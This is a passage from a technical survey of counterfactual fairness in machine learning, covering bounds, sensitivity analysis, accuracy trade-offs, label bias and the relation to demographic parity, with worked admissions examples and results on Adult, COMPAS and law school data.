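Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to everyone who passed and 0.2 to everyone who failed. In model 1, a woman who failed is gentle and would also have failed as a man, so her counterpart gets 0.2. In model 2, she is assertive and would have passed as a man, so her counterpart gets 0.9. The equally weighted average of her score and her counterpart's is 0.2 in model 1 and 0.55 in model 2. If the university believes model 1 but model 2 is true, it will leave the classifier's scores alone, and every applicant's score will differ from their counterpart's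 by 0.7.

Both models satisfy the assumptions of Zhou and colleagues' optimality theorem, because manner is independent of sex and can be recovered from sex and interview result together. The theorem can't be used to identify the right counterpart, only to decide what to do with it once it is known.

The truth can also lie between the two models. If a share p of the women who failed would have passed as men, the expected score of their counterparts is 0.2 + 0.7p, and the data are consistent with any p from 0 to 1. If we also assume that nobody who would pass as a woman would fail as a man, equal pass rates imply that nobody's result depends on sex, which is model 1. The residual method also leads to model 1, because it subtracts the same pass rate of one half from women's and men's results.

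### When the counterpart's score is identified

A quantity is identified if the data and the assumed causal graph together determine its value. *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) gives a criterion for when the counterpart's score is identified. It assumes that the graph is known and that each variable has its own independent background factors, but it makes no assumptions about the form of the equations.

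Whether the data determine the counterfactual depends on the profile, the set of features used to describe a person. According to the criterion, the counterpart's expected score is identified if and only if the profile contains no feature that the sensitive attribute influences and that in turn affects the score. If the university describes an applicant only as a woman, her counterpart's expected score is 0.55 in both models. If it adds that she failed the interview, that score could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. Counterfactual fairness uses everything known about a person, so most useful classifiers have this problem.

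The criterion misses one case. Suppose the profile leaves out the interview result but includes a congratulatory letter that the university sends to everyone who passes, and the classifier ignores the letter. The letter reveals the result, so the counterpart's score is as uncertain as before, even though nothing in the profile affects the score. Wu, Zhang and Wu prove the criterion for a graph in which features like the letter are unrelated to the classifier's inputs once the other variables are known, but state it for all graphs.

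When the score is not identified, the data may still limit it. Let c stand for the features that the attribute does not influence and m for those that it does. If the profile contains all of them, Wu, Zhang and Wu's bounds are

min_{m*} f(c, m*, a′) ≤ expected score of the counterpart ≤ max_{m*} f(c, m*, a′).

The counterpart has the same c and the other value of the attribute, and could have any value m* of the affected features. The method averages over affected features outside the profile instead of taking the worst case. Subtracting the person's own score from the counterpart's lowest and highest possible scores gives bounds on the gap. For the woman who failed her interview, the gap is between 0 and 0.7.

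An auditor who tolerates gaps of up to τ can then call the classifier fair if the whole interval lies between −τ and τ, and unfair if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise the data are inconclusive. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes the same difficulty for decisions in general, where bounds can be too wide to support recommending any option. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that bounds are guaranteed to contain the truth only if their assumptions hold.

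### Correcting decisions for the worst case

Wu, Zhang and Wu also use their bounds to correct a classifier's yes/no decisions. For each original decision and each combination of inputs, a linear programme sets the probability of a positive final decision. It minimises the expected share of wrong decisions while keeping the bounds on the gap within [−τ, τ] for every profile. The final decision is a random draw with the resulting probability, so two people with identical records can get different decisions.

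They tested the method on 100,000 simulated people, whose true counterparts are known. All the variables were yes/no, and τ was 0.05. In the table, the gap is how much a disadvantaged person's chance of a positive decision would rise if they belonged to the other group.

| Profile | Bounds on the gap in the data | True gap in the data | True gap, logistic regression | True gap, after correction |
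|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 to 0.399 | 0.328 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.177 to 0.471 | 0.467 | 1.000 | 0.049 |
| 3 | −0.082 to 0.147 | −0.038 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.145 to 0.374 | 0.145 | 1.000 | 0.048 |

The bounds contained the true value for every profile, and the correction kept every true gap below 0.05. For the first profile, the correction created a gap where logistic regression had none, because the programme uses any available tolerance to increase accuracy. The corrected predictor's decisions were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the original logistic regression and 56.6% for a predictor that used only features the attribute does not influence.

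On Adult, where nobody knows the true gaps, Wu, Zhang and Wu report bounds. The last column shows them for one profile.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Bounds on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no correction | 77.2% | 0.398 to 1.000 |
| Residuals | 73.9% | −1.000 to 0.000 |
| Linear programme | 69.5% | −0.007 to 0.050 |
| Only features that sex does not influence | 66.9% | 0 |

The residual method did badly here and also failed in the simulation. These were hard tests for it, because adding a fixed amount makes little sense when a feature can only be yes or no.

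The accuracy figures are comparable only with one another, because this version of the Adult dataset seems to have had a different mix of incomes from the full one. On the full dataset, always predicting a low income would be right about 76% of the time. That rule is counterfactually fair and the programme could have returned it, but the programme's accuracy was only 69.5%.

The interview example shows why the worst-case guarantee is so restrictive. A woman's chance of admission must be within τ of the chance for any man, whether he passed or failed, because either could be her counterpart. Two women's chances can therefore differ by at most 2τ. With τ = 0.05, passing the interview can raise a woman's chance of admission by at most ten percentage points, down from 70, and with τ = 0 it cannot change her chance at all.

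More generally, if the profile contains every affected feature, a tolerance of zero leaves only the features that the attribute does not influence. On Adult, the programme beat the predictor that uses only those features by 2.6 points, so most of that gain probably comes from allowing a tolerance of 0.05.

The original classifier also has little effect on the corrected accuracy, which changed by less than 0.1 points in both experiments when a support vector machine was used instead of logistic regression. The programme has access to all the classifier's inputs, so it can replace the original rule with a new one fitted to past outcomes. An institution with no record of those outcomes can't use the programme.

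### When the graph is only partly known

Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, extend this approach to cases where the causal graph is only partly known. Algorithms that learn causal graphs from data often leave the direction of some arrows undetermined, so some features are definitely descendants of the sensitive attribute, some are definitely not, and some might be.

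The number of graphs that fit the data grows extremely fast with the number of variables, so checking them all would take too long. Su and colleagues show that it is enough to consider which of the uncertain features are descendants of the sensitive attribute. Their algorithm finds these uncertain features from the arrows next to the sensitive attribute and from independence tests. It then takes the worst case over the possibilities and corrects the decisions much as Wu, Zhang and Wu do.

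In a simulation with 20 variables, the bounds contained the true gap for all four profiles, but for three of them the bounds also included zero. For one profile, the true gap was 0.211 and the bounds ran from −0.023 to 0.232, so an auditor could not have told which group was at a disadvantage. Each profile contained only two features, so the gap is an average over everyone who shares them.

On Adult, COMPAS and a public health insurance dataset, the correction reduced the measured gap from 0.19–0.25 to 0.04–0.05, while accuracy fell by 3.1 to 3.6 points. But Su and colleagues did not know the true graph for these datasets, so they treated as true a graph picked at random from those compatible with the one they had learned. The test therefore could not reveal an error in the learned graph.

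### Tighter bounds

Wu, Zhang and Wu's bounds allow for every value that the affected features could take, but don't account for how many people could have changed from one value to another. Suppose 90% of men and 50% of women pass the interview. If 90% of people would pass as men and 50% would fail as women, at least 40% would do both, so at least four fifths of the women who failed would have passed as men. The expected score of the counterpart of a woman who failed is therefore between 0.76 and 0.9, while the simpler bounds are 0.2 and 0.9.

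Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turn this reasoning into a general method in *PC-Fairness*. They sort people by how a feature would respond to its causes. In the interview example there are four types: people who would always pass, never pass, pass only as a man, or pass only as a woman. A linear programme then finds the largest and smallest gaps that can arise from shares of these types that fit the data. These bounds are the tightest that the graph and the data allow, and the method also works for path-specific effects.

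In one simulation, the true path-specific effect was 0.179. An earlier method bounded it between −0.261 and 0.266, while the new method bounded it between 0.177 and 0.184. On the Adult dataset, the new method narrowed six of eight intervals.

These bounds take a lot of computation. A yes/no feature with four yes/no causes already has 65,536 response types, although the programme has to include them only for the variables that make the effect unidentified. Wu and colleagues use the bounds to measure unfairness and leave correcting a classifier to future work.

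Tight bounds can also be useless. When the simulation allowed a hidden common cause of the variables, every interval was exactly 1 wide, so given the data, the chance of a positive decision in the counterfactual case could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Sampling the possible models

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) also allows hidden common causes, but samples causal models instead of searching for the extremes. Its algorithm repeatedly assigns values of the hidden factors to the people in the data, chooses equations that reproduce everyone's records, and calculates the fairness measure in the resulting model. It then reports an interval containing 95% of the sampled values. The method works for any counterfactual fairness measure as long as the data are categorical.

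They applied it to COMPAS risk scores, counting scores above 5 out of 10 as high. Women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences would have been 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score if they had been men. Women charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences would have been 2 to 41 points less likely to get one. For the other two groups of women, the interval included zero.

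For race, the result was determined by the assumed graph, which had no path from race to the score. The tool therefore counted as counterfactually fair, although Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute the whole difference to common causes of race and the score. Nabi and Shpitser had used a different graph and estimated a direct effect.

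The range that contains 95% of the samples also depends partly on how likely the analyst assumed each model to be beforehand, since the data cannot distinguish between the models that fit them. In the interview example, if the analyst considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, the 95% interval for the counterpart's score runs from about 0.22 to 0.88. This excludes both model 1, which gives 0.2, and model 2, which gives 0.9. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

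### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. On the university's test, men score ten points more than women on average. If the women who apply are d points better prepared than the men, perhaps because less confident women stay away, then coaching must add 10 + d points. A university that corrects for only ten gets each counterpart wrong by d points.

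Zhou and colleagues' bound then limits the difference between the averaged scores of a person and their true counterpart to at most 0.025d. The difference could reach 0.1 only if the women were at least four points better prepared. People who know the applicants can judge whether that is plausible.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) develops such an analysis for predictors trained on residuals. For the law school data, the analysis takes these steps.

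1. Fit a model in which race influences GPA, and race and GPA influence the LSAT score, with independent error terms e_G and e_L. Train a predictor on the estimated errors.
2. Fit a second model in which the two error terms have a correlation p, as they would if something unrecorded affected both GPA and LSAT.
3. Generate each student's counterpart from the second model, but estimate the counterpart's errors with the first.
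4. Average the squared differences between the predictions for students and for their counterparts.

Repeating this for different values of p shows how quickly fairness worsens. With more than two features, the method searches for the set of correlations that causes the most unfairness, with each correlation no larger than a chosen limit.

On the law school data, unfairness jumped when p moved away from zero, stayed almost flat between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. A survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service gave a similar curve. In both cases the unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, but the figures are not directly comparable because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor's outputs, not by comparing people with their counterparts.

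A short calculation suggests why the curve is flat. When the errors are correlated, the first model attributes part of the hidden cause's influence on the LSAT to GPA, so its LSAT residual is e_L − k·e_G for some number k, instead of e_L. Race influences neither error term, so a predictor that uses this residual is still counterfactually fair. With enough data and flexible enough equations, the unfairness should be zero for every p short of a perfect correlation.

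The experiments therefore probably measured something else. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that slightly wrong equations caused the first jump and numerical problems caused the final rise. Hidden causes connected with the sensitive attribute, like the difference in preparation above, are more dangerous, and these experiments did not include one. A sensitivity analysis measures the risk without changing the predictor, and somebody still has to decide how much hidden influence is plausible.

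### Fairness under several models at once

If experts disagree about which of a few specific models is correct, one can look for a predictor that is nearly fair under all of them. Exact fairness under all of them is usually too strict a requirement. In the interview example, model 1 requires women and men with the same result to get the same score. Model 2 requires women who passed to get the same score as men who failed, and women who failed to get the same score as men who passed. Only a predictor that gives everybody the same score meets both requirements.

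Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, therefore allow a tolerance ε. A predictor is approximately fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, a person's score and their counterpart's differ by at most ε. The probability reflects uncertainty about the person's background factors. Training minimises

average prediction loss + λ·Σ_j average of max(0, |f(x, a) − f(x′_j, a′)| − ε),

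where x′_j stands for the counterpart's features according to model j. Differences smaller than ε cost nothing, and λ sets the weight of the larger ones.

Averaging the fair predictions of the different models would be simpler, but the result can be unfair under some of them. An applicant who failed the interview would get 0.375, halfway between 0.2 and 0.55, and one who passed would get 0.725. If model 2 is true, the predictions for a person and their counterpart still differ by 0.35.

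Russell and colleagues tested their method on the law school data, using Kusner and colleagues' knowledge and residual models, and on COMPAS, using two causal models that differed in some arrows. On the law school data, prediction error grew as the tolerance shrank. On COMPAS, both a linear classifier and a neural network beat a constant prediction even at strict settings, and their accuracy approached that of the unconstrained classifiers as the tolerance grew. The researchers chose the smallest λ for which the fairness condition held for at least 95% of individuals under both models.

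The method needs counterparts only during training, and the finished predictor predicts from an ordinary record. But the method requires training a new predictor, and it offers no protection if the true model is missing from the list. The interview example is unusual because its two models are the extremes, so a predictor that is nearly fair under both is nearly fair under every model between them.

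The models on the list can also represent moral disagreements. Russell and colleagues imagine a strict meritocrat who objects to changing the number of hours a student has studied when working out what would have happened had that student been of another race. A second model can keep those hours fixed. A predictor that stays within the tolerance under both models approximately meets each side's standard, so no one has to decide which side is right.

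## What counterfactual fairness costs in accuracy

Among applicants with preparation of 55, 37.8% of the women and 73.1% of the men finish the degree, so even the best fair score, 0.554, is wrong for both groups. Zhou and colleagues calculate the least error that exact fairness must add. This excess risk is the expected error of the best fair predictor minus that of the best predictor with no fairness requirement.

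### The smallest possible cost

The calculation, like the proof that averaging is optimal, assumes that sex is independent of preparation and that sex and test score together determine preparation.

Take everybody with background factors u. Let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' shares of the population and Δ the difference between their true rates of success. The best fair score is the weighted average of the two rates. It moves the scores of group 0 by p₁Δ and those of group 1 by p₀Δ. Moving a score away from the true probability raises the expected squared error by the square of the distance, so the total increase is

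p₀·(p₁Δ)² + p₁·(p₀Δ)² = p₀p₁Δ².

The product p₀p₁ is the variance of the sensitive attribute, σ_A². Averaging over all levels of the background factors gives Zhou and colleagues' formula for squared error:

excess risk = σ_A² · E_U[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²].

For applicants with preparation of 55, this is 0.25 × 0.354², or 0.031.

For cross-entropy, also called log loss, the increase for each person is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their true probability and the score they get. It is 0.063 for the women and 0.066 for the men, an average of 0.065 nats (a nat is the unit of information when one uses natural logarithms). In general, the excess risk is

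I(A; Y | U),

the conditional mutual information between the attribute and the outcome. It measures how much learning a person's sex would reduce the uncertainty about their outcome if one already knew their preparation. At this level of preparation, the fair score has an expected log loss of 0.687, hardly better than the 0.693 from giving everybody 0.5.

Entering every applicant as a man increases the error about twice as much, by 0.062 in squared error and 0.136 nats in log loss, because the women's scores are then off by the whole gap instead of half of it.

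Counterfactual fairness does not reduce accuracy if people with the same background factors have the same chance of success in both groups. This is true of the car insurer, whose most accurate price is already fair.

The formula also gives a small excess squared error when one group is small, even if that group's scores change a lot. If women were 5% of applicants, the excess at a preparation of 55 would be only 0.006. Almost all of it would come from the women's scores, which would move by 0.336, compared with 0.018 for the men's.

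If women and men differ in preparation, σ_A² becomes the variance of sex among people with the same preparation, and the formula for log loss otherwise stays the same.

### Why classification accuracy can miss the cost

Accuracy is how often a yes/no decision is right, so it changes only when a score crosses the cut-off. The table shows how much averaging reduces accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Preparation | Extra squared error | Extra log loss (nats) | Lost accuracy |
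|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.031 | 0.065 | 12.2 points |
| 80 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0 |

When preparation is 30, the women's score rises from 0.047 to 0.115 and the men's falls from 0.182 to 0.115. Both groups' probabilities are now less accurate, but the prediction for everyone is still "does not finish". If a person and their counterpart are on the same side of the cut-off, their average is too, so averaging cannot change the decision. In such cases, the lost accuracy would not affect a lender that only accepts or rejects applicants, but it would affect one that sets interest rates by risk.

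Averaging also has the same accuracy as entering everybody as a man, because the two methods make the same decisions at all three levels. But entering everybody as a man has twice the excess squared error.

The formulas compare the best fair predictor with the best unconstrained one, but a trained classifier may not be the best unconstrained predictor. For example, it may exaggerate the difference between women and men, in which case averaging can make it more accurate. A correction can therefore leave accuracy unchanged or raise it without contradicting the theorem.

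Whether fairness reduces accuracy also depends on the fairness criterion. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, point out that studies reporting no trade-off often examine equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies automatically. But even a perfect predictor can violate counterfactual fairness, so better data or a better model will not necessarily eliminate the loss of accuracy.

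### Paying for part of the correction

An institution can reduce the cost by correcting its scores only partly:

partly corrected score = w · fair score + (1 − w) · original score.

With w = ½, the woman with 55 points gets 0.466 and her counterpart 0.643. The gap between them halves, from 0.354 to 0.177, while the excess squared error is 0.008, a quarter of its value at w = 1. In general, the gap is proportional to 1 − w and the excess error to w², so each equal increase in w narrows the gap by the same amount but adds more error than the one before.

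Zhou and colleagues mixed each method's scores with an ordinary predictor's on their simulated law students, which gave a curve of error against total effect for each method. Their averaging rule, with a predictor trained on estimated counterparts, had the lowest error at any given total effect.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* proves that mixing is the best way to relax its own requirement. That requirement compares the distributions of women's and men's scores at each level of ability, and measures unfairness by squared distance. If α is the share of the original unfairness that may remain, the most accurate predictor is

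f_α = √α · f* + (1 − √α) · f₀,

where f* is the best unconstrained predictor and f₀ the best fair one. Its excess risk is (1 − √α)² times that of f₀. Removing 90% of the unfairness therefore costs 47% of the full price. Removing 99% costs 81%, so the last 1% accounts for almost a fifth of the total.

A user may prefer to set an absolute limit, or unfairness budget, B. The method then estimates the existing unfairness Û from the calibration sample and chooses

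√α = (B − δ)/(2Û),

with a maximum of 1. The allowance δ covers estimation error and shrinks as the sample grows. If B is at least δ, the final unfairness stays within the budget with high probability.

This rule is very cautious. Suppose the sample is so large that δ is negligible, and the budget is half the existing unfairness. The rule then gives √α = ¼, which leaves only about a sixteenth of the unfairness. The accuracy lost is 56% of what would be lost by removing all the unfairness, when 9% would have been enough to meet the budget.

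The allowance is also too large for most real samples. With two groups and a smoothness constant of 1, the formula for δ exceeds the largest unfairness that bounded scores can have unless the sample contains at least about 2.6 million people. The Law School data contain fewer than 22,000. The method can still work well on smaller samples, as it did in the experiments, but the theorem cannot guarantee it will meet a useful budget.

 

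Varying the strength of a fairness penalty during training gives a similar range, from an ordinary predictor to one that gives everybody the same number. We can learn little about a method from a single point in this range, so *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) proposes comparing whole curves of unfairness against error and preferring the method that is fairer at every level of error.

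### What each causal path costs

Correcting only some of the paths from the attribute to the outcome can also limit the loss of accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim divide the total loss among the direct path, the indirect path through features that the attribute influences, and a "spurious" path. The spurious path covers associations that the attribute does not cause, as when the women in a dataset happen to be younger than the men.

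For any set of paths S, they define the best predictor that removes the effects along S and keeps the remaining effects as large as they are in the real outcomes. The cost of going from S to a larger set S′ is

E[loss of the predictor for S′] − E[loss of the predictor for S].

Removing one path after another gives a series of such costs, which add up to the total.

How much each path contributes depends on the order. To see this in the university's case, measure test scores M and first-year marks Y from the men's averages, and suppose

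M = −10A + ε_m and Y = −2A + 0.5M + ε_y,

where ε_m has a standard deviation of 10. Plečko and Bareinboim's linear example has this form. Removing the direct path first adds 2 to the expected squared error, and removing the indirect path afterwards adds 47.5. In the reverse order, the indirect path costs 37.5 and the direct path 12. The total is 49.5 either way. (Their printed formula would give 44.5, because it counts the term that involves both paths at half its size.)

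They therefore average over all possible orders. This gives each path its Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint cost. Here the direct path's share is 7 and the indirect path's is 42.5.

Counterfactual fairness alone would increase the error by much less than 49.5 in this example. A woman's marks are seven points lower than her counterpart's on average, so Zhou and colleagues' formula gives an increase of 7²/4 = 12.25. The linear example has no constant term, so it treats everybody as a man, which doubles this part to 24.5. The other 25 comes from discarding the test score. A counterfactually fair predictor could instead add ten points to women's test scores and keep using them. That predictor's direct and indirect effects would cancel, but Plečko and Bareinboim require each effect to be zero. Their finding that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension"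 therefore concerns a stricter requirement than counterfactual fairness.

They applied the method to the salaries of American government employees, with gender as the attribute. Removing the indirect path, through education, work and family status, increased the error most. Removing the direct path narrowed the gap between women's and men's average predictions the most for each unit of extra error. On COMPAS, with race as the attribute, removing the indirect path lowered the AUC by about 12% and removing the spurious path lowered it by about 6%, while removing the direct path barely lowered it.

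Such figures can matter in court. Plečko and Bareinboim note that American employment law may let an employer use a feature linked to a protected attribute if the business needs it, and that some European rulings have accepted a loss of accuracy as a justification. But their ratio of fairness gained to accuracy lost uses the gap between group averages, so a path can score badly even if it produces large differences between individuals and their counterparts.

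### Why the measured losses do not form a ranking

The studies described so far report very different losses.

| Study | Data | Influence removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues, residuals | Law School | All influence of race and sex | Error up 5.2% |
| *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* | Law School | Race, among students of equal estimated ability | Error up 5.4% |
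| Nabi and Shpitser | COMPAS | Direct influence of race | Accuracy down 1.4 points |
| Chiappa and Gillam, 15,000 steps | Adult | Sex, directly and through marital status | Accuracy down 3.3 points |
| Wang and colleagues, adjusted features | Adult | All influence of gender and race | Accuracy down 1.5 points |
| Wu, Zhang and Wu | Adult | All influence of sex, in the worst case | Accuracy down 7.7 points |
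| Arévalo and Oliva | Adult | Direct influence of sex | Accuracy from 0.3 points down to 0.4 up |

The four Adult results differ partly because the methods remove different things. Attribute-flip averaging loses the least accuracy but leaves most of the attribute's influence in place, while Wu, Zhang and Wu guard against every counterpart that the data allow. The estimation method also matters, even for the same paths. Nabi and Shpitser lost ten points and Chiappa and Gillam lost 3.3, mainly because Nabi and Shpitser averaged over features that Chiappa and Gillam corrected.

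A loss of a few percentage points of accuracy can also be a large share of a classifier's improvement over always predicting the most common outcome. Chiappa and Gillam's uncorrected model was only about seven points more accurate than always predicting a low income, and their correction removed about half of that improvement.

The causal graph can affect what a correction removes. For the Law School data, Robertson and colleagues use a graph with two arrows that Kusner and colleagues' graph lacks, from earlier grades to the LSAT and from the LSAT to first-year grades. In a linear model, adding these arrows would change a correction that removes only race's direct influence, but not one that removes its whole influence. This is because some of the influence that is direct in Kusner and colleagues' graph passes through the LSAT once the arrows are added.

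A small loss of accuracy may also mean that the correction was incomplete. For example, the optimal-transport method left a fifth of the unfairness when it relied on an autoencoder's estimate of ability. A useful comparison would need the same data, graph, paths and fairness test for every method, and these studies do not share them.

### Accurate about what?

All these figures depend on the recorded outcome being correct. Suppose the university's records showed a committee's past judgments of who was suitable, not who finished the degree. At a preparation of 55, the committee approved 37.8% of women and 73.1% of men. The table gives the excess squared error of three sets of scores under different assumptions about how many were really suitable.

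| Truly suitable | Original scores | Averaged scores | Everybody scored as a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.8% of women, 73.1% of men | 0 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| 55.4% of both | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 73.1% of both | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0 |

If the committee marked women down and men up by the same amount, averaging improves accuracy by exactly as much as it appears to reduce it on the recorded judgments. If the committee judged men correctly and underrated women, the correction that appeared to reduce accuracy most is the most accurate. The records are identical in all three cases, so no test on them can show which case is right.

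*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) concludes that if the labels contain past unfairness, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is really one between fairness and unfairness, and the correct decision can be one that disagrees with the label. Researchers often mention this problem, but *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that they rarely measure the bias in the labels. Its method for detecting bias in human judgments requires a separate source of true answers.

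A few datasets do have such a source. *ABCFair* (2024) used school-performance data with both a biased and an unbiased label for each case, and trained several fairness methods on the biased ones. As the predictors became fairer, their accuracy fell on the biased labels but rose on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so the usual test can favour the wrong method. These tests covered fairness methods in general, but the same problem affects any comparison based on recorded labels.

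Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, found the same reversal in simulated credit data. They trained classifiers with increasingly strong penalties on the difference between the groups' average predictions. Stronger penalties lowered the AUC on ordinary test data but raised it on data from the simulated fair world, where the attribute had no effect.

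Leininger and colleagues' second experiment used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Since nobody can observe the fair world here, they tested the classifiers on records rewritten to remove the influence of race, and performance again rose with fairness. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the rewriting makes approval rates nearly equal. A classifier pushed toward equal predictions will therefore match the rewritten outcomes better, whatever caused the original difference.

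Classifiers trained and tested on the rewritten mortgage data had AUCs of 0.712 and 0.713, compared with 0.716 on the original data. The classifiers were predicting different outcomes, so the similar AUCs do not show that fairness barely reduced accuracy. Leininger and colleagues justify equal rates by assuming that past discrimination and biased data collection explain the whole difference between groups, but a critic could reject that assumption.

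*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) explicitly makes a comparable assumption, that an unbiased label exists but a biased person who meant to be accurate recorded a different one. It then weights the training examples so that learning from the recorded labels is equivalent to learning from the unbiased ones. The result depends on describing the bias correctly.

### When the label records a real event

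A lender can object that whether a borrower repaid is a matter of fact, and that a score that predicts repayment less accurately will cause real losses. The mortgage data can't be used to test this objection, because their label records whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. The same objection applies to the university if its label is finishing the degree and its records are correct. In that case, the first row of the table applies, and averaging lowers accuracy by 0.031.

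Kusner and colleagues accept that loan default is an objective measure, but they give the example of a prejudiced employer whose discrimination causes the default. This is a moral reason to accept a less accurate forecast, but it does not make the forecast more accurate. When the outcomes are a biased committee's records, the apparent loss of accuracy may not be real, because accuracy is being measured against biased records.

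Arrests are real events, but they are an incomplete record of crime. In Kusner and colleagues' policing example, a person who was never arrested may have committed a crime and not been caught. A classifier can therefore predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about who committed a crime, especially in neighbourhoods where the police seldom patrol.

Accurate records can still mislead if some people are missing from them. A bank learns about default only from the people it lends to. If it used to demand better finances from women, the women in its records will be unusually reliable, and their repayment rate will be a poor guide to that of the women it turned away. *How to be fair?* (2024) distinguishes this selection bias from label bias, and finds that reweighting the records corrected selection bias but not label bias. The bank would therefore have to know which bias its records have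 before it could choose a remedy or say how much accuracy it had given up for fairness.

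## What a counterfactually fair score can justify

Under Zhou and colleagues' averaging rule, a woman with 55 points gets a score of 0.554 and a man with 55 points gets 0.341. His counterpart is a woman with 45 points, so his score is the average of 0.5 and 0.182. If he asks why the woman ranks above him, the university can answer that she is ten points better prepared. He may dispute the causal model behind that answer. Critics of counterfactual fairness doubt that the answer would be good enough even if the model were correct.

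### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to the much simpler rule that scores should have the same distribution in every group. They offer two theorems, one for each direction.

The first theorem is that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. Its main premise is that the background factors are independent of the attribute. Under counterfactual fairness, changing the attribute leaves the distribution of scores unchanged for every record. Averaged over a group, the distribution of scores therefore depends only on the background factors, which have the same distribution in every group. For example, the university's corrected scores satisfy demographic parity because they depend only on preparation, and women and men are equally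 prepared. Kusner and colleagues noted a version of this result earlier, in an appendix.

The theorem provides an easy test. If the distribution of scores differs between groups, either the scores are not counterfactually fair or the theorem's premise is false. Rosenblatt and Witter ran such a test on the law school data, with four groups defined by race and sex. Predictions from Kusner and colleagues' knowledge model passed (p = 0.95), but predictions from the residual model failed (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Regression makes residuals uncorrelated with race and sex, but not necessarily independent of them.

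However, the definition does not include the premise. If the women who apply are better prepared than the men, a score based on preparation is counterfactually fair and is higher for women on average. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, adds in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the path-specific versions have no simple connection to parity either.

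The second theorem, which Silva rejects, goes from parity to counterfactual fairness. Given any predictor that satisfies parity, Rosenblatt and Witter declare its output, u, to be the person's background factor. A new predictor that returns u does not change when the attribute changes, so it is counterfactually fair. They call this modification trivial. They also accept that a predictor with parity can be unfair under a causal model specified by someone else, since their theorem lets them build the model to suit the predictor.

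Silva replies that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anyone's test score. A general example of his shows the difference when applied to the earlier case in which women's test scores have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and men's have mean 60 and standard deviation 15. The university scores each applicant by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's mean:

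Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A.

Both groups now have the same distribution of scores, so parity holds exactly. But suppose coaching suits some people better than others, so that the results a person would get as a woman and as a man have a correlation of only 0.6. A woman with 55 points scores 0.5. As a man she would score 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Across all applicants, the average absolute difference between a person's score and their counterpart's is 0.71. This difference would be zero only if the correlation were 1, and no data can confirm that it is.

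If everybody's test score shifts by the same amount, a linear predictor with parity is counterfactually fair. Silva argues that this fairness depends on the constant shift, which is a strong causal assumption that no experiment could confirm.

The same goes for the simple methods that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend. One of them takes each person's rank within their group and gives them the score at that rank in the whole population. On the law school data, its root mean squared error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge model and 0.908 for the residuals. It also keeps everyone in the same order within their group, which Rosenblatt and Witter value because people can understand it. An institution can defend this method as counterfactually fair if it believes people would keep their rank in the other group, but not on the basis of parity alone.

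### When a group test can stand in for the counterfactual

Parity is also not always the right group criterion to compare with counterfactual fairness. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) work out which criterion coincides with it, depending on how the attribute and the recorded outcome came to be associated.

- If race affects which crimes end up in the records but not who commits them, the matching criterion is demographic parity.
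- If the data cover only people who had a lab test, and both illness and social status make a test more likely, it is equalized odds.
- If a bank has data only on people who chose it because of their finances and their group, it is calibration, which requires that among people with the same prediction, the same share of each group turns out positive.

Anthis and Veitch checked this on the Adult data with an invented attribute and three artificial biases. The table shows how much the groups differ on each criterion for a predictor that is counterfactually fair in all three settings.

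| Source of the association | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty labels | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection by outcome | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection by features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

A lender that tested a counterfactually fair predictor for parity could therefore reject it only because of how its customers entered the data.

The predictor in these tests was attribute-flip averaging with population weights. It is fair here because of an assumption that Anthis and Veitch call "purely spurious" association, under which the features that the attribute influences add no information about the outcome once one knows the attribute and the other features. The university's test score violates this assumption because sex influences the score and the score is the only evidence of preparation.

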